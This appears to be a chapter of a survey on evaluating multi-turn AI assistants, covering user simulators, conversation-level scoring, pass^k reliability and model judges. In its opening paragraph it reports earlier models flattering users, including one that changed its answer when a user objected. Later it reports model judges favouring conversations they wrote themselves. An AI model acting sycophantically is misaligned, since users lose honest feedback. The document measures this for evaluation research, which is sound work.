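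A later version does select for bad behaviour. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview continue them. Both were less sycophantic than their predecessors. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

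Like other tests built from cases selected for difficulty, this one can't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Deployment Simulation can, but a random sample of ChatGPT messages would include few from conversations that had gone badly wrong, and an average over the whole sample would hide how the model handled those few.

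## Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

A replay has to stop after the new model's first reply, because the recorded user was responding to a different one. A user simulator is a program, usually a language model instructed to play a person, that can continue the conversation by reading each reply and writing the next user message. In the removal firms example, a simulated customer could choose the firm with the made-up price and ask for the email, so the tester would see both mistakes.

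Simulated users cost little and never get tired, but if they behave differently from real ones, the results may not hold for real use.

### How a simulated customer works

A simulator needs a goal and usually some facts that the tested model can't see. It may also have a persona (a short description of the character it plays) and rules for when to reveal each fact and when to stop. The sharding experiment uses a restricted simulator that gives at most one fact per message.

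*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, and many later studies use it. It has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings, and a written policy it must follow. GPT-4 plays the customer and is given its own instructions and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. Her persona is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and return the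 bottle.

The simulator ends the conversation with a stop signal. A program then checks that the database exactly matches the expected state after that one return, and that the agent's messages contained both amounts. The conversation can otherwise take any course. The check misses some mistakes. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the policy and still pass.

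This kind of check works only if the instructions lead to a single correct result. If they left out how a customer wants to pay, the simulator might choose a different method from run to run, which would change the final database. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running each shop task more than 40 times and examining the tasks that the agent rarely or never completed. Precise instructions make the grading fairer, but they also give the simulated customers much more definite requests than many real customers have.

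Because the simulator words its messages differently each time, a tester can also see how reliably an agent handles the same request. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task in all of eight attempts was only about 25%.

### What the user's reactions add

In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built Intent-Eval, compared a simulated user with replayed messages on the same tasks. TurnFlow has 490 scenarios in which a user's requirements build up over several turns. In one, a beginner asks for an Excel stock tracker, then adds barcode scanning, live updates across several locations and demand forecasting, and finally asks for a timeline to build it all within a couple of months. A good assistant would tell him that this is now a large software project and can't be built in that time.

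The simulator works in three steps. First, a language model reads the tested model's reply and records, for example, whether the reply asks a question or breaks a requirement. Fixed rules then decide what the user does next, such as answering the question or pointing out the problem. Finally, a language model writes the user's message. Because of the rules, two models that make the same mistake get the same reaction, even if they word it differently. When Chen and colleagues instead gave a language model the whole scenario and let it decide what to reveal, it often ended the task too early or let side issues crowd out the final request.

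They then ran 200 matched cases in four ways:

| Where the earlier turns come from | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| A fixed history, with only the last reply new | 32.5% |
| User messages replayed from an earlier run | 35.0% |
| A simulated user who reacts to each reply | 36.5% |
| Templates that state the facts in a fixed order | 43.5% |

The first three rates are close, so a reacting user made little difference to the average, but it made more difference to individual cases. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the failing model the user messages from the successful conversation. It then passed 45.8% of the time. Models that had passed failed 54.2% of the time when given the user messages from the failed conversation. When a model received the user messages from its own earlier conversation, the result changed in only 3.6% of cases.

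A recorded conversation therefore seems to carry over some of the original model's success or failure. However, the comparison doesn't include a second fresh conversation between the same model and the simulated user, which might also have ended differently. The averages fit OpenAI's finding that replaying an older model's conversations gives fairly similar failure rates. Replay is less suitable for judging how a model would handle a particular conversation.

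The nine models in the main test passed between 42.9% and 59.6% of the scenarios. They passed at least 87% of those that required keeping track of explicit requirements, but on average only about a quarter of those where the project had grown too large or the original decision needed to be reconsidered. Chen and colleagues call TurnFlow a stress test and don't claim that such conversations are common. They had people rate the simulated conversations for naturalness, but no person played the user.

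### When 451 people replaced the simulator

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Each participant read the instructions that the simulator normally gets, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey about it. Three separate groups covered every task. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

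To compare the models with people, they defined the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- Communication style covers features such as message length and politeness.
- Information pattern covers how much the user reveals early on, and how many order numbers and similar details each message contains.
- Clarification covers how often the user sounds unsure, asks questions or challenges the agent.
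- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
- Outcome calibration measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people, on tasks of similar difficulty.
- Evaluative alignment measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

The first four scores each combine several measures. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

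100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a simulated user contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's messages, which gives a score of about 48. A simulator that used polite words a third as often as people do would get the same score as one that used them three times as often.

For outcome calibration, the researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels and averaged the gap between the two success rates across them. An average gap of 10 percentage points gives a score of 90. The evaluative alignment score falls in the same way as the average difference in ratings grows.

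| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 | 71.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 44.9 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| Evaluative alignment | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 73.4 |
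| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 59.2 |

People scored 92.7 instead of 100 because the three groups of participants also differed from one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku (61.8), although newer GPT models mostly did better than older ones. All 31 models are older than today's leading ones.

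### Too polite, too forthcoming and too patient

In one conversation, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and the order number. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, gave those facts in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

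The same differences appear across the tasks. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People complained more, for example by calling a fee ridiculous, while simulators tended to politely suggest that the agent try something else. The complaint figures are rough because the researchers searched all messages for certain words and didn't check whether the agent had just made a mistake.

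The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. Some of the gap may come from mistakes by the human participants. τ-bench accepts only one final database, so a participant who forgot one of the customer's preferences could make the agent fail. The researchers used GPT-5 to remove conversations with poor role-playing, but it may have missed some of these mistakes.

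A simulated user can also behave unrealistically without distorting the success rate. As a simulated user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates as closely as the groups of people matched one another, yet its index was only 60.3. A tester who only needs the success rate should look at outcome calibration rather than the whole index.

The simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did on most questions about the experience. GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points more human-like than people did on a three-level scale, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. It rated task success slightly lower than people did.

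τ-bench's automatic check often disagreed with people too. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that it passed. Neither side is always right. The check rejects reasonable alternatives, while a customer may not notice that the agent broke a rule.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't easily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share that sounded unsure rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

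### A model trained to write the user's side

A language model trained as an assistant learns to be clear, complete and helpful, which may be why it is unusually easy to help when it plays the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models, called UserLM, to write the user's messages instead. They took about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each user wanted. Given this summary and the conversation so far, UserLM learned to produce the user's next message or, after the last reply, a marker that ends the conversation.

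They compared it with real users and with GPT-4o playing a user:

| Test | Real users | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 94.0 | 74.4 | 94.6 |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal (lower is better) | 1.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | – | 1.4 | 63.5 |
| Looking human to an AI-text detector | 90.2 | 3.3 | 80.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | – | 38.9 | 94.0 |
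| Keeping to the original goal | – | 71.0 | 94.7 |

In the test of whether a simulated user stays in role, the user asks a quiz question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it usually gave an answer, as an assistant would.

Naous and colleagues then used both simulators in conversations based on 65 of the mathematics and Python tasks from the sharding experiment. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6 when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower score a more realistic estimate.

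The lower score has at least two other possible causes. UserLM-8B gave only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. It also often invented requirements, such as naming a function "rabbit", which could make a correct program fail a test that expects a different name. Real users also leave things out and add requirements, but nobody measured how GPT-4o scored with people on these tasks, so we can't tell which simulated user produces the more realistic score.

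### Profiles taken from real users

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested in *SimulatorArena* whether simulated users lead to the same judgements of assistants as real users do. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid workers used nine models for help with a mathematics problem or a document. Each conversation took more than 20 minutes, and the workers rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

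GPT-4o then played each worker, with and without a detailed profile. The profile described what the worker understood or preferred and how they wrote, including the range of their message lengths. A language model extracted most of the profile from the worker's conversation. A separate model rated how well the assistant did with the simulated user.

The researchers averaged the simulated users' ratings of each assistant by difficulty level or type of document, then compared these averages with those from people. With profiles, the rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Simulation cost less than 3% as much as using people.

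These correlations may be somewhat too high. Each worker's profile comes from the same conversation whose rating the simulation is meant to match. Part of the profile, such as which concepts the worker struggled with, may reflect how well the assistant in that conversation explained those concepts. A stricter test would take each profile from a conversation with a different assistant.

### Do these results conflict?

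The studies measure different things. Naous and colleagues mostly measured whether simulated messages look like those of real chatbot users. Dou and colleagues measured whether simulated and real users rank assistants in a similar order. The User-Sim Index measures whether simulated users' behaviour, success rates and ratings are close to those of real users. A simulator that raised every assistant's success rate by ten points would still rank the assistants correctly, but the rates would be wrong.

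The same distinction helps explain why two findings about profiles are compatible. Dou and colleagues improved the ranking by giving each simulated user the traits of a particular person, while Zhou and colleagues made the index worse by giving every simulated customer the same general instructions.

UserLM-8B's index of 62.0 is harder to reconcile with its good results in ordinary chat. Its small size can't fully explain the score, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5 with only a prompt. A more likely reason is that UserLM was trained on instructions that were short summaries without details, while a τ-bench customer has a name, order numbers and conditional preferences to keep track of. In these tasks, UserLM put nearly twice as many identifying details into each message as people did, and sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. It did beat GPT-4o on error reaction.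 UserLM may therefore be a good choice for open-ended chat, but its results there don't carry over to customer service.

### Which simulator trains the better assistant?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared user simulators by training a copy of a small assistant against each one with reinforcement learning, then asking people which copy they preferred. One simulator was an ordinary model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model after training on users' messages from WildChat, much like UserLM.

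In the main comparison, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, so people detected no benefit from the training. The assistant trained with the WildChat-based simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the other trained assistant.

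Testing with the role-playing simulator would have hidden this difference. The two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100 with it, but 72.9 and 82.5 with the WildChat-based one. Assistants trained with the role-playing simulator improved when it was given personas, but they were still worse than those trained with the WildChat-based simulator. Using a larger model helped only the WildChat-based simulator.

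This supports learning from real conversations, at least for open-ended work. The two trained assistants didn't differ significantly on WildBench's mathematics and coding tasks, and Suh and colleagues leave tasks like those in τ-bench to future work. The study therefore doesn't contradict UserLM-8B's low index.

### Correcting simulated messages before they count

A single bad message from the simulator, such as a repeated request for something the agent has already provided, can spoil the rest of a conversation. *ToolTurns* checks for such messages. Its simulated user starts with a vague question, such as when the next big game is, and holds back the details: the NBA, the Los Angeles Lakers and October. The simulator reveals these if the agent asks, then writes two follow-up requests based on what the agent said.

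The model that writes the user's messages also checks each one for 11 kinds of fault, such as repetition or inventing facts that the assistant never gave. If it finds any, it rewrites the message before the assistant sees it. In a trial, it rewrote 536 of 1,272 messages, and a separate set of rules detected 41% fewer faults in the rewritten versions than in the originals. People preferred the rewritten message in 63.3% of 120 blind comparisons.

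The rewriting helped most with messages that were repetitive, didn't follow from the conversation or didn't move the task forward. It didn't noticeably help with formulaic wording, the most common complaint, and it hardly changed the quality scores of whole conversations. Choosing the better of two simulated messages doesn't show that either resembles what a real user would write.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed all three requests in 39.8% of conversations. Each agent gets different follow-up requests, which may explain some of the differences in scores.

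### Screening agents before customers see them

A simulator can be less accurate if a company uses it only to decide which versions of an agent to try on real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* describes how Nubank, a Brazilian bank, does this for its agents that handle bank card requests. Snowglobe, a commercial simulator, simulates the customers and generates made-up results for the agent's tool calls, so no test can cancel a real card. Two of the report's authors work for Guardrails AI, which sells Snowglobe.

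The bank compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four agent versions already in use. The simulated customers wrote far too much. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of real conversations, but in only 22.4% of simulated ones. The simulation still correctly identified the best and worst versions and swapped only the middle two. A simpler simulator, GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt, ranked the best version last. The bank's results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because they cover only four versions.

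Nubank then used the simulator to develop a new agent that handles a wider range of requests. In a live trial, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old agent. A satisfaction score (the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would discourage others) was 36.69 points higher.

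Next, the bank tried 29 configurations of the agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations and selected one based on an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In simulation, this model often failed to retrieve information, so the developers improved its prompt before the live trial. The share of sessions completed without a person then rose by another 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

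These trials show that the chosen agents worked well with customers, but not how much the simulator contributed, because Nubank didn't also develop an agent without it for comparison. The bank also didn't try the rejected configurations on customers, so it can't know whether relying on the simulation led it to reject a better one.

### What to check before trusting a simulator

A tester can make three checks without recruiting any users:

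1. Read a sample of conversations alongside the hidden instructions, and count the facts that the simulator left out, changed or revealed too early.
2. Compare the simulated messages with logs from the same service, including how often users correct the assistant or give up. Averages aren't enough, because a simulator that made every message the same length could match the real average without behaving like the service's users.
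3. Repeat the test with a different model playing the user. On 100 TurnFlow scenarios, this changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4 points. Agreement between two simulators is reassuring, but both may be too patient.

The remaining checks need people to do a sample of the same tasks with the same agents. The tester should then compare the agents' success rates with people and with the simulator, separately for easy and hard tasks. For example, an agent might succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones with people, but on 70% and 50% with the simulator. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, both averages are 60%, even though the simulator results are off by 20 points for each kind of task.

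The sample should also include several agents, some of them close in ability, to check whether the simulator ranks them as people do. If the tester adjusts the simulator to match people's conversations, the final comparison needs different people and tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks from each area.

How closely the simulator has to match real users depends on what the tester will use the results for. If the tester is choosing which agents to try on customers, the simulator needs to rank the agents roughly correctly. If the tester is publishing an expected failure rate, the simulator needs to produce the same success rates as people. The tester should then repeat the comparison with people when the agent's behavior changes, for example when it starts asking more questions, because customers will respond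 differently.

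## How should a whole conversation be scored?

A tester can grade a conversation on its individual replies, any changes it makes to a file or database, how much of the user's time it takes, or whether it leaves the user pleased or annoyed. The same conversation may pass on one of these and fail on another.

### One conversation, five verdicts

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to put her mother's eye appointment on the family calendar, for Tuesday 14 July at 10:30. The assistant puts it on her work calendar and says it's done. She points out the mistake, and the assistant adds an entry to the family calendar, but at 11:30. She corrects the time and the assistant changes it. Its last message gives the right calendar, day and time, but it never deletes the entry on her work calendar.

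| What the tester grades | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The last reply | Pass, because every detail in it is right |
| Every reply | One of three is right, or 33% |
| The final state of the calendars | Fail, because the work calendar has an entry she didn't ask for |
| The user's effort | Three turns where one would have been enough, and two corrections |
| The user's own judgement | Perhaps 3 out of 5, since she got what she wanted but had to check it |

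Grading only the last reply is easiest, but it misses both corrections. Grading every reply shows where the trouble started, but averaging those grades gives a mistake she can fix in seconds the same weight as one she can't undo.

For tasks that change something, the final state is usually the best basis for the main score. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, that an agent carries out for a simulated user. As in τ-bench, a program compares the final records with the required ones. Many failed attempts looked fine because the agent had made valid changes and ended the conversation normally. The result still depends on which records the program inspects, and a check that looked only at the family calendar would pass the assistant.

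Effort is easy to count but hard to weigh against success. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) counts how often the user repeats, corrects or restates something, and notes that this number can be high even when the agent completes the task reliably. *RideWay* (2026) combines effort and success in one score. A failed task gets zero, and a successful one loses a fixed proportion of its score for each turn and each tool call beyond what people judged necessary. *RideWay* fits these discounts to human preferences, but if each extra turn took off 10%, the calendar conversation would score 0.9² = 0.81 for its two extra turns. The training reward in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) gives effort a weight of only 0.01, so even the most laborious conversation loses just 0.01 points. Reporting success and corrections separately is clearer, since a reader can't recover them from the combined score.

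The woman can judge things that no program checks, such as whether she would trust the assistant again. But she doesn't know about the entry on her work calendar. Simulated users can't easily replace her judgement, because they tend to rate assistants too highly.

### Replies in one conversation are not independent

The assistant got the time wrong only because it had to enter the appointment again after choosing the wrong calendar. Its two mistakes are therefore weaker evidence of how often it fails than two mistakes in separate conversations would be.

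*ToolTurns* shows the same kind of dependence. Its best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 69.6% of individual requests. If the three requests in a conversation succeeded or failed independently, it would complete all three in about 34% of conversations (0.696³). It did so in 39.8%. Some conversations may be harder than others, or an agent that finds the right tool early may keep benefiting from it.

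This matters for the margin of error. If a test has n conversations of m replies each, and the scores of two replies in the same conversation have a correlation of r, the replies carry about as much information as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 100 conversations, five replies in each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 500/3, or about 167. A tester who treats them as 500 independent replies will be too confident about small differences between models. One remedy is to calculate the margin of error by resampling whole conversations instead of single replies.

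### Which conversations reach turn five?

The average score often falls in later turns, but this can happen without the model getting worse, because harder conversations may last longer. Suppose a test has 60 easy conversations, which end after two turns, and 40 hard ones, which last for five. The model gets 90% of replies right in every turn of the easy ones and 60% in every turn of the hard ones. Its average is 78% for the first two turns and 60% after that, although it doesn't get worse in any conversation. The average for later turns can also be biased upward if users give up when things go badly, because the conversations that continue will be the ones that went well.

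*ThReadMed-QA* is a useful example because its sample shrinks partway through. The test uses 238 conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where patients ask verified doctors questions. A model answers each patient message in turn, with its own earlier answers in the conversation history. GPT-4o then compares each answer with the doctor's and scores it 0, 50 or 100.

| Patient's message | Conversations | GPT-5's average |
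|---|---|---|
| First question | 238 | 75.2 |
| First follow-up | 238 | 64.3 |
| Second follow-up | 238 | 59.0 |
| Third follow-up | 109 | 61.4 for the third to fifth together |
| Fourth follow-up | 61 | |
| Fifth follow-up | 40 | |

The first three scores come from the same 238 conversations, so the fall from 75.2 to 59.0 can't be explained by some conversations ending sooner than others. That could affect the later scores, including the small rise to 61.4, which is also within the margin of error. Every conversation in the test has at least two follow-ups, so the results don't cover patients who asked one question and left.

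### Harder questions or an ill-fitting history?

The follow-ups might be harder than the opening questions. They might also fit the conversation badly, because the patients were replying to a doctor, not GPT-5. For example, a patient might ask how long to keep taking an antihistamine that GPT-5 had never recommended.

The researchers tested this by replacing the model's earlier answers with the doctor's real ones, so that each follow-up question fit the conversation before it. GPT-5's score on the second follow-up dropped further, from 59.0 to 50.0. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also did worse, while Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered only 3.6 of the 25 points it had lost. The researchers conclude that harder questions are the main cause of the decline.

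The doctors' answers removed both the ill-fitting history and GPT-5's own earlier mistakes, so the result is good evidence that neither explains most of GPT-5's drop in score. It is weaker evidence that the questions were harder. The doctors' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so a model that imitated the doctors might have left out a warning that the grading required. The judge also saw only the current question, the doctor's answer and the model's reply, so GPT-5 could lose points for not repeating a warning from its first answer if the doctor gave the same warning in the third.

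A cleaner test would be to rewrite each follow-up as a complete opening question that includes all the facts from earlier in the conversation, and have doctors check that the request is unchanged. If GPT-5 still scored about 59, that would mean the questions themselves are harder.

Mistakes also tended to follow other mistakes. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer, but only 6.3% of the time after a fully correct one. The researchers describe this as cascading errors. However, a difficult medical case would produce several wrong answers in a row even if none of them caused the next, and GPT-5 didn't improve when the doctor's answers replaced its own.

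### 80% success, five times in a row

GPT-4o's 25% for eight attempts at the same τ-bench task is an example of pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts. If the probability of success in one attempt is p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with an 80% chance of success has a 0.8⁵ = 0.328, or about 33%, chance of succeeding five times in a row. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, here 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%.)

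An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has the same average score as one that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest, but its pass^5 is 33% rather than 80%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the company can have a person handle the tasks it fails. The unreliability measure in the sharding experiment also detects variation between attempts at the same task.

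Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that testers must therefore calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. This made a large difference in Thinkingbox, where Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. Raising that average to the 20th power would suggest that it succeeded all 20 times on 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. Kimi-K3's average was only 9 points lower, at 57.4%, but it succeeded every time on just 17.6% of tasks.

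The estimate for each task also needs care. If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimated chance of five successes in a row is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, but that method overstates reliability on average.

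More attempts at the same tasks can't replace more tasks. In an example by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure is 7.3. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on work without a conversation, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of 300 attempts and had a pass^5 of 33%. The attempts covered only 20 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the 59% runs from 43% to 74%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been about 53% to 65%.

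For conversations, *GRADUS* (2026) reports results on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 90% and GPT-5.2 averaged 86%, but their pass^3 scores, which measure how often all three attempts at a task succeed, were 82% and 76%. Some of this inconsistency between attempts may come from the simulated user. Repeated attempts are still far from standard, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many studies report only the average success rate, often from a single run.

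### Can a model judge find a planted mistake?

Programs can check a calendar, but they can't easily detect whether an assistant contradicted itself or dodged a question, so testers usually leave that to a model judge. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges by planting known mistakes in conversations.

GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual filing. In one, the assistant makes a single mistake, for example by forgetting an instruction or inventing an answer. In the other, the assistant handles a similar situation well. A judge earns credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the turn with the mistake and the type of mistake. Automatic checks and further filtering left 652 of 1,200 pairs.

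Tang and colleagues rate judges and pairs on one Elo scale, like chess players. A judge with rating R solves a pair with difficulty D with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a rating of 1959, and Claude Opus 4.7 has 1510. Failure to ask for clarification was the hardest mistake to catch, with a median difficulty of 1525. On a pair of that difficulty, Gemini would succeed about 92% of the time and Opus about 48%. Invented answers were among the easiest to catch, at 849, and Opus would succeed on about 98% of pairs at that level.

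Judges did better on conversations they had written themselves. When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer of the conversations, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh among the judges and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. A judge is therefore safer if it neither wrote the test conversations nor is one of the models under test.

Real grading is harder than this because a judge that reads a single conversation has nothing to compare it with, whereas the judges in RankJudge could rely on one conversation being better. Tang and colleagues also had the judges score conversations one at a time from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations over 4 points higher than the flawed ones, but the difference was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges.

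### Judges agree with people on narrow questions

*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) tests spoken conversations and grades each one against its own written criteria. Six model judges applied these criteria and agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 to 0.87. Agreement is lower with broader questions. In ToolTurns, kappa was 0.68 for whether the agent had met a request and 0.53 for five general qualities such as relevance and efficiency.

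Some of the disagreement between a judge and people arises because people also disagree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what models do when a user disputes a claim. When a judge and a person each sorted the outcomes into four categories, their kappa was 0.52, but the kappa between two people was only 0.54. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Where they agreed, the judge's agreement with them was 0.93 on a yes-or-no scale and 0.63 on a graded one. A tester should therefore have at least two people label the same sample before blaming the judge for a low kappa.

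A judge can also agree with people about something that doesn't matter much. In ToolTurns, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overall score for dialogue quality but the second-lowest success rate. In one conversation, it scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality but failed all three requests. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between quality and success was only 0.23. An agent can get a high quality score by giving coherent answers and making few tool calls, even if it doesn't do what the user asked.

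### When should a clarifying question earn credit?

A clarifying question is worth asking if the answer could change what the assistant does, the assistant can't find the answer itself, and guessing would, on average, cause the user more trouble than the question. The woman with the calendar had already said which one she meant, so the assistant should get no credit for asking her again. Suppose she had only said "the calendar", and there was a 30% chance that the assistant would choose the wrong one. If a mistake takes her two minutes to fix, she would lose an average of 36 seconds when the assistant guesses, so a question she can answer in 15 seconds is better. If the chance of a mistake were 5%, she would lose only 6 seconds on average, and the assistant should add the entry and tell her where it is.

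Several recent tests measure parts of this. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests coding agents, counts how many of the missing facts an agent obtains and how many turns it needs. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) records both the turn at which an agent has enough information and the turn at which it answers. Comparing the two shows how many turns the agent wasted after it had enough information, or whether it answered correctly by luck before it had enough. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalises redundant questions and forces an answer if the agent is still asking at the turn limit. However, it measures the burden of a conversation mostly by the amount of text the assistant writes, which may differ a good deal from the user's effort in answering the assistant's questions.

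If the conversation can continue after the assistant asks a clarifying question, the simplest rule is to give no points for the question itself. A useful question then raises the score by leading to a better result, and a pointless one adds a turn to the user's effort. Giving separate points for asking could encourage a model to ask when it already has enough information.

This rule doesn't work when a test stops after one reply, as most tests built from recorded conversations do. The rubric then has to state in advance whether a clarifying question would pass. Otherwise, a checklist may fail a sensible question, as in the food bank example. Even people find it difficult to decide which questions are sensible. When Tang and colleagues read 120 of their pairs, they found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label. Eleven of those involved a failure to ask for clarification, although that type made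 up only about a fifth of the pairs they drew from. Where reviewers disagree about whether a question was necessary, the rubric should accept both a question and an answer that states its assumption.
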